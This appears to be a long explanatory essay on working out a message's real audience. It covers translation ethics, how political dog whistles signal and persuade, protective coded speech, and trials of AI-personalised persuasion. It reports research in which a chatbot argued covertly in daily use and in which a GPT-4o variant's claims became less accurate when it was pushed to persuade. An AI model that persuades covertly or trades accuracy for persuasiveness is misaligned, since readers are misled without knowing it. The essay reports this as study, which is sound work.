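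Careful Persian is a sensible default, even before the assistant considers asking whom the message is for, because one wrong guess does more harm than the other. If the assistant writes carefully for Iranians and the user only wanted to be seen making a gesture, the user has lost nothing. If it assumes the Persian is for show and takes less care, real readers may get a bad or misleading message.

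### Should the translator think about the audience at all?

Some translation scholars would say that most of this reasoning is outside the translator's job. Schäffner reports Werner Koller's view that the source text is the standard for "translation proper", whatever the translation is for. Peter Newmark complains that functionalists stress the message at the expense of the original's richness and authority. House argues that skopos theory never properly defines "function", and that it reduces the original to an "offer of information" which the translator may accept or reject. When someone adds a new purpose to a text, as in an abstract or a children's edition, House prefers to call the result a version. By that standard, a Persian message cut to fit an image would also be a version.

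Professional codes also call for restraint. The code of ethics of the Australian Institute of Interpreters and Translators, for example, has separate principles on accuracy and impartiality. Under the code, translators should not show bias towards either the author or the intended readers, and should keep translating separate from advocacy and advice. This restraint is practical, because a client who reads no Persian cannot spot a translator's private adjustments, and a translator who guesses at motives may guess wrong. Translation also transforms existing text, and some AI companies' rules give assistants more latitude with that than with writing new text.

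Functionalists reply that a translator can't avoid thinking about purpose. Persian has no neutral form between formal and familiar, so the translator has to choose based on who is speaking to whom. Schäffner notes that fidelity to the source is one legitimate skopos, or purpose, so a client who wants a close translation can have one. House concedes that the choice between overt and covert translation depends partly on the reasons for translating and on the implied readers, but regards these as social matters, separate from the linguistic comparison that should come first.

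Literal wording doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *Function plus Loyalty* (Nord, 2007) describes a German New Testament that Nord translated with the theologian Klaus Berger. Most Bibles call Jesus "Lord" of the Sabbath, but theirs says he has the right to interpret the Sabbath in people's favour. A reviewer objected that translators must be faithful to the words, structures and sounds of the original. Nord answers that when the text was written, being "lord" of a law meant having the competence and right to interpret it. If so, the familiar wording misleads modern readers. The reviewer could still reply that readers should get the phrase and work out its meaning themselves, which is partly why Nord and Berger explained their method in a preface.

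Pym charged that functionalism trains "mercenary experts" who will serve any purpose a client pays for. Nord accepts that the purpose rule alone could seem to let the end justify the means, and adds a principle of loyalty to limit it. Under this principle, translators have responsibilities to the author, the client and the readers of the translation, and may have to disclose what they have done and why. In an earlier article, Nord defines loyalty as a duty not to deceive a translation's users by departing from their expectations without telling them.

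Nord's principle of loyalty gives the translator a reason to write good Persian, which Vermeer's rules did not. An Iranian who comes across the post is a reader of the translation, and the translator owes that person an honest text even if the client had someone else in mind. English-speaking followers are harder to place in Nord's scheme because they see the Persian but don't read it. They still depend on the translator, because if the English text expressed sympathy but the Persian beside it contained a threat, most of them would share the post without knowing about the threat.

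## How can one phrase say different things to two audiences?

A dog whistle is an expression that carries an extra message for some listeners but seems ordinary to the rest, like a whistle that dogs can hear and humans can't. People who miss the extra message usually think they have understood everything, unlike the followers who share the Persian post, who at least know that it contains words they can't read.

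The term "dogwhistle" originally described an unintended effect in opinion polls. The philosopher Jennifer Saul (2018), in *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language*, traces it to a 1988 remark by Richard Morin of the *Washington Post*. Small changes in the wording of a question sometimes changed the answers a great deal, apparently because "respondents hear something in the question that researchers do not." The term later came to mean mainly a deliberate trick by politicians.

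### Who notices, and who means it

Saul classifies dog whistles by whether the people who respond to them notice the extra message, and by whether the speaker means to send it.

Saul calls a dog whistle overt when its intended listeners recognise the code and everyone else misses it. In his 2003 State of the Union address, George W. Bush spoke of "wonder-working power" in the goodness, idealism and faith of the American people. Most listeners heard a patriotic cliché, but fundamentalist Christians use the phrase, which appears in a well-known hymn, for the power of Christ. They could take Bush to be talking about Christ's power, or could just notice that he talked as they did. Even insiders may disagree about what a coded phrase means. When Saul presented the example to American audiences, some Christians thought the first reading was exactly right and others thought it would be heresy.

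A covert dog whistle influences people who don't notice it. Saul's main example is an advertisement from the 1988 US presidential campaign, which attacked Michael Dukakis over a Massachusetts scheme that let prisoners out on temporary leave. It told the story of Willie Horton, who raped a woman and stabbed a man while on leave. The advertisement never mentioned race, but it showed a photograph of Horton, who was Black. The political scientist Tali Mendelberg argued that it made white voters' existing racial attitudes affect their choice of candidate, and that it lost much of its effect once the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson called it racist. In *Dogwhistles* (Oxford University Press, 2024), Saul renames the two types "overt code" and "covert effect", which makes the difference clearer.

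Speakers can send either type by accident. Saul illustrates the overt type with an imagined debate in which a conservative candidate condemns the *Dred Scott* decision, an 1857 ruling that no Black person could be a US citizen. Opponents of abortion often compare that ruling to *Roe v. Wade*, so they hear a promise to oppose abortion. A left-wing rival who doesn't know this condemns *Dred Scott* too, for fear of seeming to support slavery, and so makes the same promise.

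The Horton advertisement is a real example of the covert case. It aired only briefly and in a small area, but news programmes replayed it many times in reports about crime and negative campaigning. Saul calls such repetitions "amplifier dogwhistles" and does not hold the people who make them responsible for the original.

A dog whistle in a text is not enough to show that the writer has a hidden audience, because the writer may have picked up the phrase elsewhere. Suppose an American council candidate asks an assistant to tidy a leaflet that promises to "get tough on inner-city crime". Saul describes "inner city" as having become a dog whistle referring to Black people in the United States. The candidate may intend that meaning, may have copied the phrase from a party leaflet, or may just mean the middle of town. Unless the candidate intends the coded meaning, the leaflet's true audience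 is the residents it addresses, though the phrase may still affect some readers. An assistant could also introduce a dog whistle itself by changing a user's "crime near the town hall" to "inner-city crime".

### Working out who is speaking

Philosophers and linguists disagree about how a phrase carries its extra message. Jason Stanley proposes that the message becomes part of the word's meaning, roughly as contempt is part of a slur's meaning. McCready (2020), in *Dogwhistles, Trust and Ideology*, objects that many people know what "welfare" means without knowing its racial associations, whereas nobody can know what "kraut" means without knowing that it is insulting. Someone can also say a friend is on welfare and coherently deny having anything against people on welfare, but can't call Angela Merkel a kraut and coherently deny having anything against Germans.

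Justin Khoo's account relies on what listeners already believe. If they think inner-city neighbourhoods are mostly Black, they will apply a remark about the inner city to Black people. But then "downtown neighborhoods" should have a similar effect, and McCready points out that it doesn't. The choice of words seems to matter even though the extra message isn't part of the words' meaning.

Robert Henderson and Elin McCready explain this by treating the choice of words as evidence about the speaker. In Henderson and McCready's *Signaling without Saying*, they build on the same sociolinguistic research as audience design. Listeners start with a belief about what kind of person is speaking, which the two linguists call the speaker's persona, and update it when they hear the phrase:

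P(persona | phrase) ∝ P(persona) × P(phrase | persona)

The probability that someone who uses a phrase has a certain persona is proportional to how likely that persona was beforehand, multiplied by how often people with that persona use the phrase. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 percent of politicians sympathise with some group, and that 40 percent of those sympathisers use a certain phrase, compared with 2 percent of other politicians. Out of 1,000 politicians, 40 of the 100 sympathisers and 18 of the other 900 use the phrase. A listener who knows these rates and hears a politician use it will therefore raise their estimate of the chance that the politician is a sympathiser from 10 percent to 40 out of 58, or about 69 percent. An uninformed listener assumes that all politicians are equally likely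 to use the phrase, so their estimate stays at 10 percent.

The model also explains why a politician would use the code. McCready gives each listener a positive or negative reaction to each persona, weights it by how likely the listener thinks that persona is, and adds up the results across the audience. The full formula also includes how much the message reveals and how much the speaker likes the persona, but the listeners' reactions are enough to show how it works. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a candidate addresses 20 informed people who like sympathisers and 80 uninformed people who dislike them. A listener who is certain that the candidate is a sympathiser counts as +1 if they like sympathisers and −1 if they dislike them.

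| What the candidate does | 20 supporters | 80 opponents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses wording that is equally common in both groups | +2 | −8 | −6 |
| Uses the coded phrase | +13.8 | −8 | +5.8 |
| Declares sympathy openly | +20 | −80 | −60 |
| Uses the coded phrase after everyone has learned the code | +13.8 | −55.2 | −41.4 |

The coded phrase comes out ahead only while the opponents remain uninformed.

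McCready also distinguishes two kinds of dog whistle. An identifying dog whistle only signals to informed listeners what kind of person is speaking, as "wonder-working power" probably did. An enriching dog whistle also changes what they take the sentence to mean. In 2014 Representative Paul Ryan spoke of a "tailspin of culture, in our inner cities in particular", and many people understood this as a claim about Black neighbourhoods. In the model, listeners first identify the persona and then use it to recover the fuller meaning.

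An informed listener can still be wrong, since at 69 percent, about three in ten of the politicians who use the phrase are not sympathisers. In 2016 Jill Stein, the Green Party candidate for US president, criticised agencies "tied to big pharma". People online accused her of opposing vaccines, although she said she thought they worked. McCready analyses the case with four personas, each for or against vaccines and for or against corporations. "Big pharma" rules out only the persona that favours both, so someone could use the phrase while distrusting drug companies and supporting vaccination, as Stein said she did. McCready nevertheless says that Stein flagged herself as a vaccine denier, because the phrase is mainly used in anti-vaccine and alternative-medicine circles. That would be good evidence only if other critics of drug companies rarely used the phrase.

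How much a phrase reveals also changes over time. *The utility of (political) dogwhistles* assesses dog whistles by their sensitivity and specificity, and describes an idealised life cycle for them. Specificity falls when journalists, opponents and people who simply like the sound of the phrase start using it. In the invented example, if use among non-sympathisers rises from 2 to 10 percent, an informed listener who hears the phrase can be only about 31 percent confident that the speaker is a sympathiser. Someone still relying on the old figures would make many false accusations.

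### Do coded appeals work?

Bethany Albertson, a political scientist, tested Bush's phrase in an experiment. She made a video of a fictional candidate for Congress, Mike Reynolds, giving a short speech about compassion. In different versions, the last sentence contained "wonder-working power", an openly religious appeal, or nothing religious. She showed the video to 402 Pentecostal Christians, whose churches often sing the hymn, and to a separate national sample.

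On a five-point scale, the Pentecostals' first impression of Reynolds averaged 3.94 with the coded phrase, 3.73 with the open religious appeal and 3.47 with neither. The national sample's averages were 3.61, 3.44 and 3.66. The coded phrase raised his rating among Pentecostals by about half a point more than with neither and barely lowered it in the national sample, where the open appeal lowered it by about a fifth of a point. The coded phrase raised Pentecostals' willingness to vote for him by only half as much, and that effect was statistically weaker.

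Politicians often speak openly about religion even when they could use coded phrases. *When Do Voters Reward Overtly Religious Appeals?* offers an explanation based on formal models and a large online experiment. When religious voters come to see a danger in placating secular ones, they are more likely to reward open appeals and less likely to reward coded ones, which they might see as timid.

Research on racial messages is much more extensive and more disputed. In *The Race Card* (2001), Mendelberg argues that most white Americans accept a norm of racial equality and will reject an openly racist message, but that a subtle one can activate their racial attitudes without their noticing. Researchers usually measure those attitudes as "racial resentment", which includes the belief that Black Americans no longer face much discrimination. They then test whether resentment predicts people's political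 choices more strongly after a racial cue.

In a national telephone survey, Jon Hurwitz and Mark Peffley asked 290 white adults whether the government should spend money on prisons for "violent criminals" or on programmes against poverty. Half the sample heard "violent inner city criminals" instead. Racial attitudes predicted the answers only in the group that heard "inner city", where racial conservatives were more likely to choose prisons and racial liberals were more likely to oppose them. Saul notes that the liberals may have consciously recognised the phrase as a euphemism, in which case it wasn't covert for them.

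In another experiment, Nicholas Valentino, Vincent Hutchings and Ismail White varied the pictures in an advertisement for Bush that attacked "wasteful" government spending. Racial resentment had no significant effect on candidate preference among people who saw no political advertisement, but it had a 62-point effect among those who saw the criticism paired with images of Black people. Even neutral pictures strengthened the link, which Saul takes as evidence that talk of government spending has itself become a dog whistle. But the link disappeared when the researchers showed Black families alongside praise for hard work, suggesting that the context of a phrase can matter as much as the phrase itself.

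The main challenge came from Huber and Lapinski's *The "Race Card" Revisited* (2006). In two experiments with more than 6,300 respondents, they found that people tended to reject explicit racial appeals, but that implicit appeals were no better than explicit ones at activating racial resentment. Mendelberg replied in *Racial Priming Revived* (2008) that many participants may never have seen the advertisements. In an earlier study that used the same web-based system, technical faults kept at least 62 percent of the first group from receiving an advertisement. Huber and Lapinski had also asked about racial attitudes just before showing the advertisements, which could have made everyone think about race. Mendelberg listed 17 experiments, with over 5,000 participants in total, in which racial cues had an effect.

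The point about question order is strong, but the one about technical faults is weaker because Mendelberg inferred the failure rate from a different study. Most of the 17 experiments compared a racial cue with no cue or with a different image, so they show much more about whether racial cues matter at all than about whether hiding them helps. In *Testing the Implicit-Explicit Model of Racialized Political Communication*, Huber and Lapinski (2008) rejected the criticisms and argued that the studies supporting Mendelberg had serious design problems of their own.

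Later results suggest that hiding a racial message matters less than it once did, at least for some targets. *The Changing Norms of Racial Political Rhetoric* reports four nationally representative survey experiments in which racial attitudes had a large and stable influence whether the message was implicit or explicit. Many people recognised the hostile content and no longer minded it. *No, You're Playing the Race Card* (Reny, Valenzuela and Collingwood, 2019) reports one experiment run before Donald Trump's rise and another run after his 2016 victory. Subtle appeals worked no better than open ones when the target was Black people, sometimes worked better when it was immigrants, and consistently worked better when it was Latinos.

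Rachel Wetts, who ran two experiments with Robb Willer on welfare and gun control, reported in Talking Points Memo that subtle racial cues most consistently swayed white liberals with high racial resentment. This group also responded most strongly to an overtly racist message, even though participants overwhelmingly called it offensive. Wetts stresses that nobody predicted this pattern, so it needs further testing. *The "Racist Card"*, a paper presented in August 2026, accepts that recent tests of Mendelberg's theory have failed and argues that they failed because accusations of racism have lost political force. Other scholars blame a weakening norm of equality.

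Newer codes may still work as Mendelberg described. *White by Another Name?* reports four preregistered experiments with 4,307 American Christians. White participants thought that a politician who worried about anti-Christian bias was also more willing to fight for white people. According to Wilkins and Al-Kire, both Black and white Christians found that message less offensive than one about anti-white bias. The experiments are good evidence that listeners hear a second message, but they measured opinions of the politician, so they don't show that the message wins votes.

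Coded language seems most useful when saying the same thing openly would still hurt the speaker, as open religious appeals did with Albertson's national sample. If an open appeal does the speaker no harm, a politician has little reason to hide it. This means pointing out a dog whistle won't reliably make it less effective, despite what happened when Jackson spoke up in 1988.

### Accusations that are hard to answer

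Someone who uses a coded phrase deliberately and someone who uses it innocently will both say that they meant only its ordinary meaning. This denial protects the first speaker, but it is a poor defence for the second, because a critic can treat it as part of the trick.

Even experts can't always tell whether someone has recognised a coded message. In 2012 the British politician Jeremy Corbyn tweeted in support of an artist whose mural was about to be removed. The mural showed hook-nosed bankers, a classic anti-Jewish image, and Corbyn's support became a scandal in 2018, when he led the Labour Party. Saul at first agreed with those who thought he must have recognised the imagery. But many of Saul's British friends hadn't, and some remained doubtful even after Saul explained it, so Saul became unsure whether Corbyn had.

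A politician's opponents often have an interest in hearing a dog whistle, and supporters have an interest in not hearing one. When Ryan, a Republican, made his remark about inner cities, the Democrat Barbara Lee called it a "thinly veiled racial attack". When Jackson called the Horton advertisement racist, many people dismissed the charge as a Democratic tactic, though Saul says the charge is very widely accepted today. Sceptics of the term can also point to how its use has spread. According to Quillette's *Whistling in the Dark* (2023), the Australian journalist Tony Wright was among the first to use it as a criticism, directed at the prime minister, John Howard, and writers have since applied it to campaigns that predate it.

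A broad definition makes these disputes worse. If "government spending" is a dog whistle, anybody who discusses a budget risks using one. Saul accepts this and concludes that such dog whistles are mostly unintentional. That is a reasonable claim about how words affect an audience, but it makes the label nearly useless as evidence about a speaker. Some expressions are also impossible to avoid. George Soros's name is a common anti-Jewish dog whistle, but he has also done things worth discussing. An assistant that treated every mention of him as a signal would wrongly suspect many users.

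### Codes that protect people

The same techniques can protect people who would suffer for speaking plainly. In the 1960s, when sex between men was still a crime in Britain, the BBC radio comedy *Round the Horne* gave two characters lines in Polari, a slang used by gay men. Gay listeners caught jokes that most of the audience missed.

A more ordinary example comes from Chinese-language restaurant reviews on Google Maps. In *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, Wan, Li and Huang (2026) found customers hiding complaints in reviews that looked positive or neutral, and explain that open criticism can expose a reviewer to social pressure or retaliation. They first checked 5,391 Chinese-language reviews of American restaurants and found coded language in only 19, or 0.35 percent. After a much wider search, they collected 900 coded reviews. Like politicians using a dog whistle, these customers want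 one group to understand and another to miss the point, but they are warning other diners about bad food.

Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, study how people disguise what they say on social media to avoid moderation and surveillance. They classify the disguises by how the writer hides the meaning, and deliberately leave out why. This is sensible because writers with different motives share many of the same methods. Anti-vaccine groups use carrot emojis for vaccinations to get past moderators, and a dissident could use the same emoji to get past a censor. Language models still recognise such codes imperfectly, and recognising one doesn't reveal whether the writer has a good reason for using it.

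### What translation does to a dog whistle

The second meaning is most easily lost in translation. A Persian translator can convey that a power works wonders, but readers who have never sung the hymn won't learn anything about the speaker's church. "Inner city" is harder to translate. The French *centre-ville* describes the right part of town but loses the American association and may suggest expensive flats. *Banlieue*, literally "suburb", replaces that association with a French one, since it often suggests poor neighbourhoods with many immigrants. Translating *banlieue* into English as "suburb" may leave readers picturing lawns rather than poor neighbourhoods.

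A translator can also expose the code by spelling it out. If a French newspaper rendered Ryan's "inner cities" as "Black neighbourhoods", its readers would understand the accusation against Ryan but not how he could deny it. The translation would also attribute to him words he had chosen not to say. A close translation with a note about the American association would explain both the accusation and how he could deny it. But when a restaurant customer is hiding a complaint from the owner, even an accurate note could reveal the complaint if the owner reads it.

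Machine translation sometimes reveals coded language by failing to translate it. Wan and colleagues noticed that some English translations of Chinese reviews contained stray pinyin (Chinese sounds spelled in Latin letters), and they used this as one way to find reviews that might be coded. A reader who knows no Chinese might also notice the pinyin and realise that something was missing, but not know what.

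Some restaurant reviewers use translation to encode complaints. Said quickly, *bù hǎo chī* ("not tasty") can sound like *bào chī*, which literally means "newspaper eat". If a customer writes "Newspaper eat" in English, the restaurant's owner sees nonsense, but a Chinese speaker can translate it back, say it aloud and hear the complaint. An assistant that corrected the English would remove the complaint.

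Translators can also create a dog whistle that the original didn't contain. The obvious English translation of the Spanish appeal *salvar a los niños* is "Save the Children", the name of a long-established charity that followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory have also adopted as a slogan. The user who wrote the appeal can't be expected to know this, and "Help children in need" would convey the same appeal without the slogan. Similarly, "grooming" is the natural English word for winning children's trust in order to abuse them, but "groomer" is also a slur against LGBTQ people in the United States, and "grooming gang" often carries a stereotype about Pakistani men in Britain. A translation could therefore mislead readers in one country and not the other.

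## Does knowing the real audience make persuasive writing work better?

The coded phrase in Albertson's experiment improved Pentecostals' impression of a candidate. Knowing the readers seems obviously useful for persuasion without coded language too. An assistant needs to know how much it helps, because guessing the audience is risky and only worth doing if it improves the text.

Guessing who the real audience is can improve a text in two ways. The assistant can fit the argument to the person addressed, for example by mentioning the cost of burst pipes to a landlord who worries about money. Or it can address the landlord but write to win over the neighbours who will also read the letter. Researchers have tested the first approach many times, recently with chatbots. There is less evidence on winning over onlookers, and most of it comes from research on other questions.

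### Fitting the argument to the reader

Moral reframing, a well-known method of persuasion before chatbots, means arguing for a position by appealing to the values of people who oppose it. *Moral reframing* (Feinberg and Willer, 2019) describes a "moral empathy gap" between American liberals and conservatives. In six earlier studies, Feinberg and Willer had found that advocates tend to argue from their own values, and that reframed arguments usually worked better on opponents. *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitude* (Kodapanakkal et al.) cites a reframed argument that described same-sex couples to conservatives as "proud and patriotic Americans".

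According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Moral Gridlock?*, Kodapanakkal's team found that moral and economic arguments about new technologies changed minds about equally well, but that the moral ones could make people less willing to compromise.

Language models made it easy to write a different argument for every reader. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person debated either another participant or GPT-4, and some opponents received the person's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate.

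People had 81.2 percent higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's side when debating GPT-4 with personal information about them than when debating a human without it. When these two kinds of opponent differed in persuasiveness, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4 percent of the time. Human debaters were not measurably more persuasive when they had the same information.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the 81.2 percent figure as the benefit of personalisation, but it also includes any advantage GPT-4 had over people to begin with. Compared with GPT-4 without the information, the increase was 48.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.9 to +127.6. The original paper called this difference statistically significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that statement in *Author Correction* after finding a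 calculation error. The experiment is therefore compatible with anything from no benefit to a very large one.

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) had a much larger sample of 8,587 Americans. GPT-4 wrote 200-word arguments on four issues. Some readers got a generic argument, some got one tailored to between one and nine of their own characteristics, and others got one tailored to characteristics they didn't have. The table shows the rise in support, in percentage points, compared with people who read nothing.

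| Issue | Generic | Correctly tailored | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

Only the difference between the averages for generic and wrongly tailored messages was statistically significant. Knowing more about the reader didn't clearly help either, since messages based on nine characteristics did about as well as messages based on one. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have relied on stereotypes, which could put off even the people they were supposed to fit.

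Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reached a similar result with 1,862 people on immigration and 1,819 on schools. Most of their messages and conversations moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 points. They detected no added effect from tailoring, though they could have missed a difference of about a point.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found a small benefit from personalisation in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants discussed a political issue with a chatbot that tried to persuade them. The researchers personalised some chatbots by giving them the person's initial opinion and reasons, and others by training them on such data. Personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average and never by more than one point. Telling the chatbot to concentrate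 on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with telling it only to be as persuasive as it could, while telling it to use moral reframing made it less persuasive.

Trials from 2026 haven't settled the question. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed people short charity appeals and let them donate from a ten-cent bonus. Some appeals were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, some were tailored to a different person's, and some were generic. In the first study, with 658 people, correctly tailored appeals raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, with 642, each correctly tailored appeal received an average of 13.7 percent of the bonus, compared with 11.1 percent for generic appeals and 11.0 percent for wrongly tailored ones. In both studies, readers found AI-written appeals less persuasive when they were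 wrongly tailored than when they were generic.

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, gave 407 people an expert recommendation about flood defences in an invented city, then had them chat with an assistant that argued against it. Every assistant used the same arguments, but some explained them in terms of the person's job, studies or hobbies. The untailored assistant was the most persuasive. The tailored ones said they were explaining things "based on your background", which may have sounded like a sales technique.

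### Why the trials disagree

The results differ partly because researchers tailored messages to different things. Most of the disappointing results involve demographic facts such as age and party. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT's messages were more influential when matched to people's psychological profiles, across studies with 1,788 participants in total. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) likewise found that political advertisements were more persuasive when they suited the reader's personality. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz argue that tailoring to a demographic fact shouldn't help unless the person cares about that fact. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agree that their own result doesn't show that AI can't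 personalise effectively.

In a conversation, people reveal what they think, so even a chatbot that starts with no information can adapt to them. This should shrink the measured benefit of giving it a profile in advance. Someone writing a letter or post can't see the reader's responses while writing, so the trials with single messages are closer to what an assistant does when it drafts a letter or post.

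Yazan and colleagues describe experiments by Lin and others in which a chatbot adapted its answers to people's political preferences. An analysis of the first three experiments suggested that personalisation was the chatbot's most effective strategy. The fourth added a group that got unpersonalised answers, and the two groups didn't differ significantly. Without such a group, researchers can easily credit personalisation with an effect that a well-written generic argument would also have had.

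*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, argues that asking whether personalisation works is less useful than asking which kind works best, and by how much, because a persuader who knows more about the reader has more options, including ignoring that knowledge. This is true of an ideal persuader, but GPT-4 had been told to use the information and sometimes used it badly.

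None of these trials quite tests the guess that matters in the tenant's case, which is who will read the letter. They vary what the writer knows about the reader, but it is always clear who the reader is. Learning that the letter is also for the neighbours gives the assistant more basic information, such as the need to include the boiler's history. The benefit could therefore be larger than in the tailoring trials, but none of them measured it.

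### Persuading the people who are watching

Research on public corrections shows that onlookers respond to arguments addressed to someone else. In *See Something, Say Something* (2018), Leticia Bode and Emily Vraga showed people an imitation Facebook feed containing a false claim about the Zika virus. Corrections from other users reduced false beliefs among the people reading the feed about as well as corrections from an algorithm did. In an earlier experiment, *I do not believe you* (2017), Vraga and Bode found that a user's correction worked only if it cited a source.

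In *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* (2019), Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch ran six experiments in which an audience encountered someone who rejected scientific findings, for instance on vaccination. The damage to the audience's attitudes was greatest when nobody answered that person. Supplying the facts or exposing the misleading technique helped, but doing both worked no better than doing one.

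Outside the laboratory, Davide Proserpio and Georgios Zervas found in *Online Reputation Management* (2017) that hotels' TripAdvisor ratings rose by about 0.12 stars after the hotels started replying to reviews. Proserpio and Zervas suggest that unhappy guests who see the replies become less willing to leave a short, poorly supported complaint. If so, replies addressed to past reviewers influence future ones.

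These studies compare answering with not answering, or one kind of answer with another. None compares a reply written for onlookers with an equally good one written for the person addressed, so they can't show how much a writer gains by knowing which audience matters more.

In international politics, a speaker can use onlookers to persuade the addressee. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), the political scientist James Fearon asked why one government would believe another's threat when bluffing is so easy. He argued that a leader who threatens publicly and then backs down will lose support at home, a loss he called "audience costs". This risk discourages bluffing, so the foreign government has more reason to take the threat seriously.

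Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, used survey experiments to test whether leaders lose public support when they back down from a threat. People who read about a president who threatened force and then backed down approved less than people who read about one who had stayed out, and this held across a wide range of conditions. *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States* repeated this experiment and three others in several democracies, and the findings largely held up. Party loyalty seems to protect leaders less than one might expect, since Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019), in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, found that Republicans and Democrats penalised Donald Trump about equally for backing down.

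But voters may object to the threat itself, not just to a leader backing down from it. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger separated these two complaints in *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016) and concluded that earlier experiments probably overstated how much people mind inconsistency. The balance between the complaints also varied by audience, so a threat that one group of supporters would punish a leader for abandoning may only annoy another group. Voters at home also hear promises of restraint, such as Abraham Lincoln's public promise during a crisis not to use military force, which he later broke.

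A president who threatens a foreign government on television may need the voters only as witnesses, in which case the foreign government is the true audience. A tenant who writes "I will go to the council on Friday" and posts the letter in the neighbours' group chat may be doing the same thing, since backing down in front of forty neighbours would be embarrassing. In that case, an assistant that rewrote the letter to stir up the neighbours would have misunderstood the tenant's plan.

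### Two replies to one review

Suppose a customer called Tom gives a bicycle shop one star: "Paid £85 for a service and the brakes failed two days later. When I rang they shrugged." Sam, the owner, asks an assistant for a reply. If Sam mainly wants to change Tom's mind, it might read:

> Hi Tom, I'm sorry. That must have been frightening, and you deserved a better answer when you rang on Saturday. I was out, so nobody in the shop could look at the bike, but they should have told you that and offered to collect it. We fitted a new rear brake cable, and new cables can stretch in the first few rides. We should have warned you. Could I collect the bike this week and look at it myself? If our work caused the fault, I'll fix it and refund your £85. If you'd rather take it elsewhere, send me what they find and the same refund applies. Sam

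If Sam mainly wants to reassure people who are choosing a bicycle shop, a different reply would do better:

> We're sorry, Tom. Brakes should not fail after a service. We recheck all brake work free for 30 days, collect any bike that isn't safe to ride, and refund the service if our work was at fault. Please ring Sam and we'll collect yours this week.

The first reply is personal and admits specific mistakes, which may soften Tom but could make a stranger wonder what else the shop forgets. The second is calmer and admits less, but Tom might find it impersonal.

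The evidence changes with the audience because different readers can check different things. Tom has the bike and can look at the cable. Strangers can't judge the cable, but they can compare a 30-day recheck with what other shops offer. They also don't know about Saturday's phone call, and explaining it would draw attention to it.

Tom will read a hundred words about his own brakes, but someone comparing five shops probably won't, so the second reply is less than half as long.

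Sam can post the short reply on the review page and send the long one in a private message. Both have to be true, so the assistant would need to ask whether the shop offers free rechecks before putting that in writing.

### What a correct guess is worth

Correctly guessing traits such as a reader's age or politics probably makes persuasive writing only slightly more effective, and the gain is often too small to detect. In the largest trial, it was under half a percentage point, compared with more than two points for concentrating on facts. An assistant can still write most of what would persuade a reader without knowing anything about their background.

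A wrong guess can cost more than a right one gains. Suppose correct tailoring adds 0.43 points, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations, and wrong tailoring loses 3.08 points, the gap between generic and wrongly tailored messages in Hackenburg and Margetts's trial. If *p* is the chance that the guess is right, tailoring pays only when

0.43 × *p* > 3.08 × (1 − *p*)

which requires the assistant to be right about 88 percent of the time. This is only a rough guide, since one figure comes from conversations and the other from single messages. The second donation study of Caffier and colleagues gives a much lower threshold. There a correct guess gained 2.6 percent of the bonus and a wrong one lost 0.1 percent, so being right 4 percent of the time would have been enough.

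These gains probably shrink outside experiments, where nobody pays people to read. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot to use in daily life. For some, it argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, that group's opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after one openly persuasive conversation in a survey. Four in ten people in the group never had a conversation that mentioned the policy.

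Knowing which group will read the text probably helps more than knowing that group's traits, but this is a judgement from examples such as the two replies to Tom. Knowing the group should help most when the onlookers lack facts that the addressee has, and hardly at all when one honest, well-supported text suits everyone.

Any benefit from knowing the audience is also available to dishonest writers. Influence operations, which try to sway a public while hiding who is behind them, depend on knowing their audience. Telling readers that a message has been tailored to them may not protect them. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested pop-up warnings on political advertisements and found that the tailored ones were still more persuasive.

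Some people are uneasy about tailoring an argument to its audience, even when every word is true. In *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla asked 249 American liberals whether they would use arguments based on values they might not share. Those who objected were mostly worried about their integrity.

Accuracy can suffer as well. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. The bicycle shop could also make its reply more persuasive but less accurate by inventing the 30-day recheck. Tom would find out when he rang, but the customers the reply was really meant for would find out only after paying.

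## How well can language models tell who a message is for?

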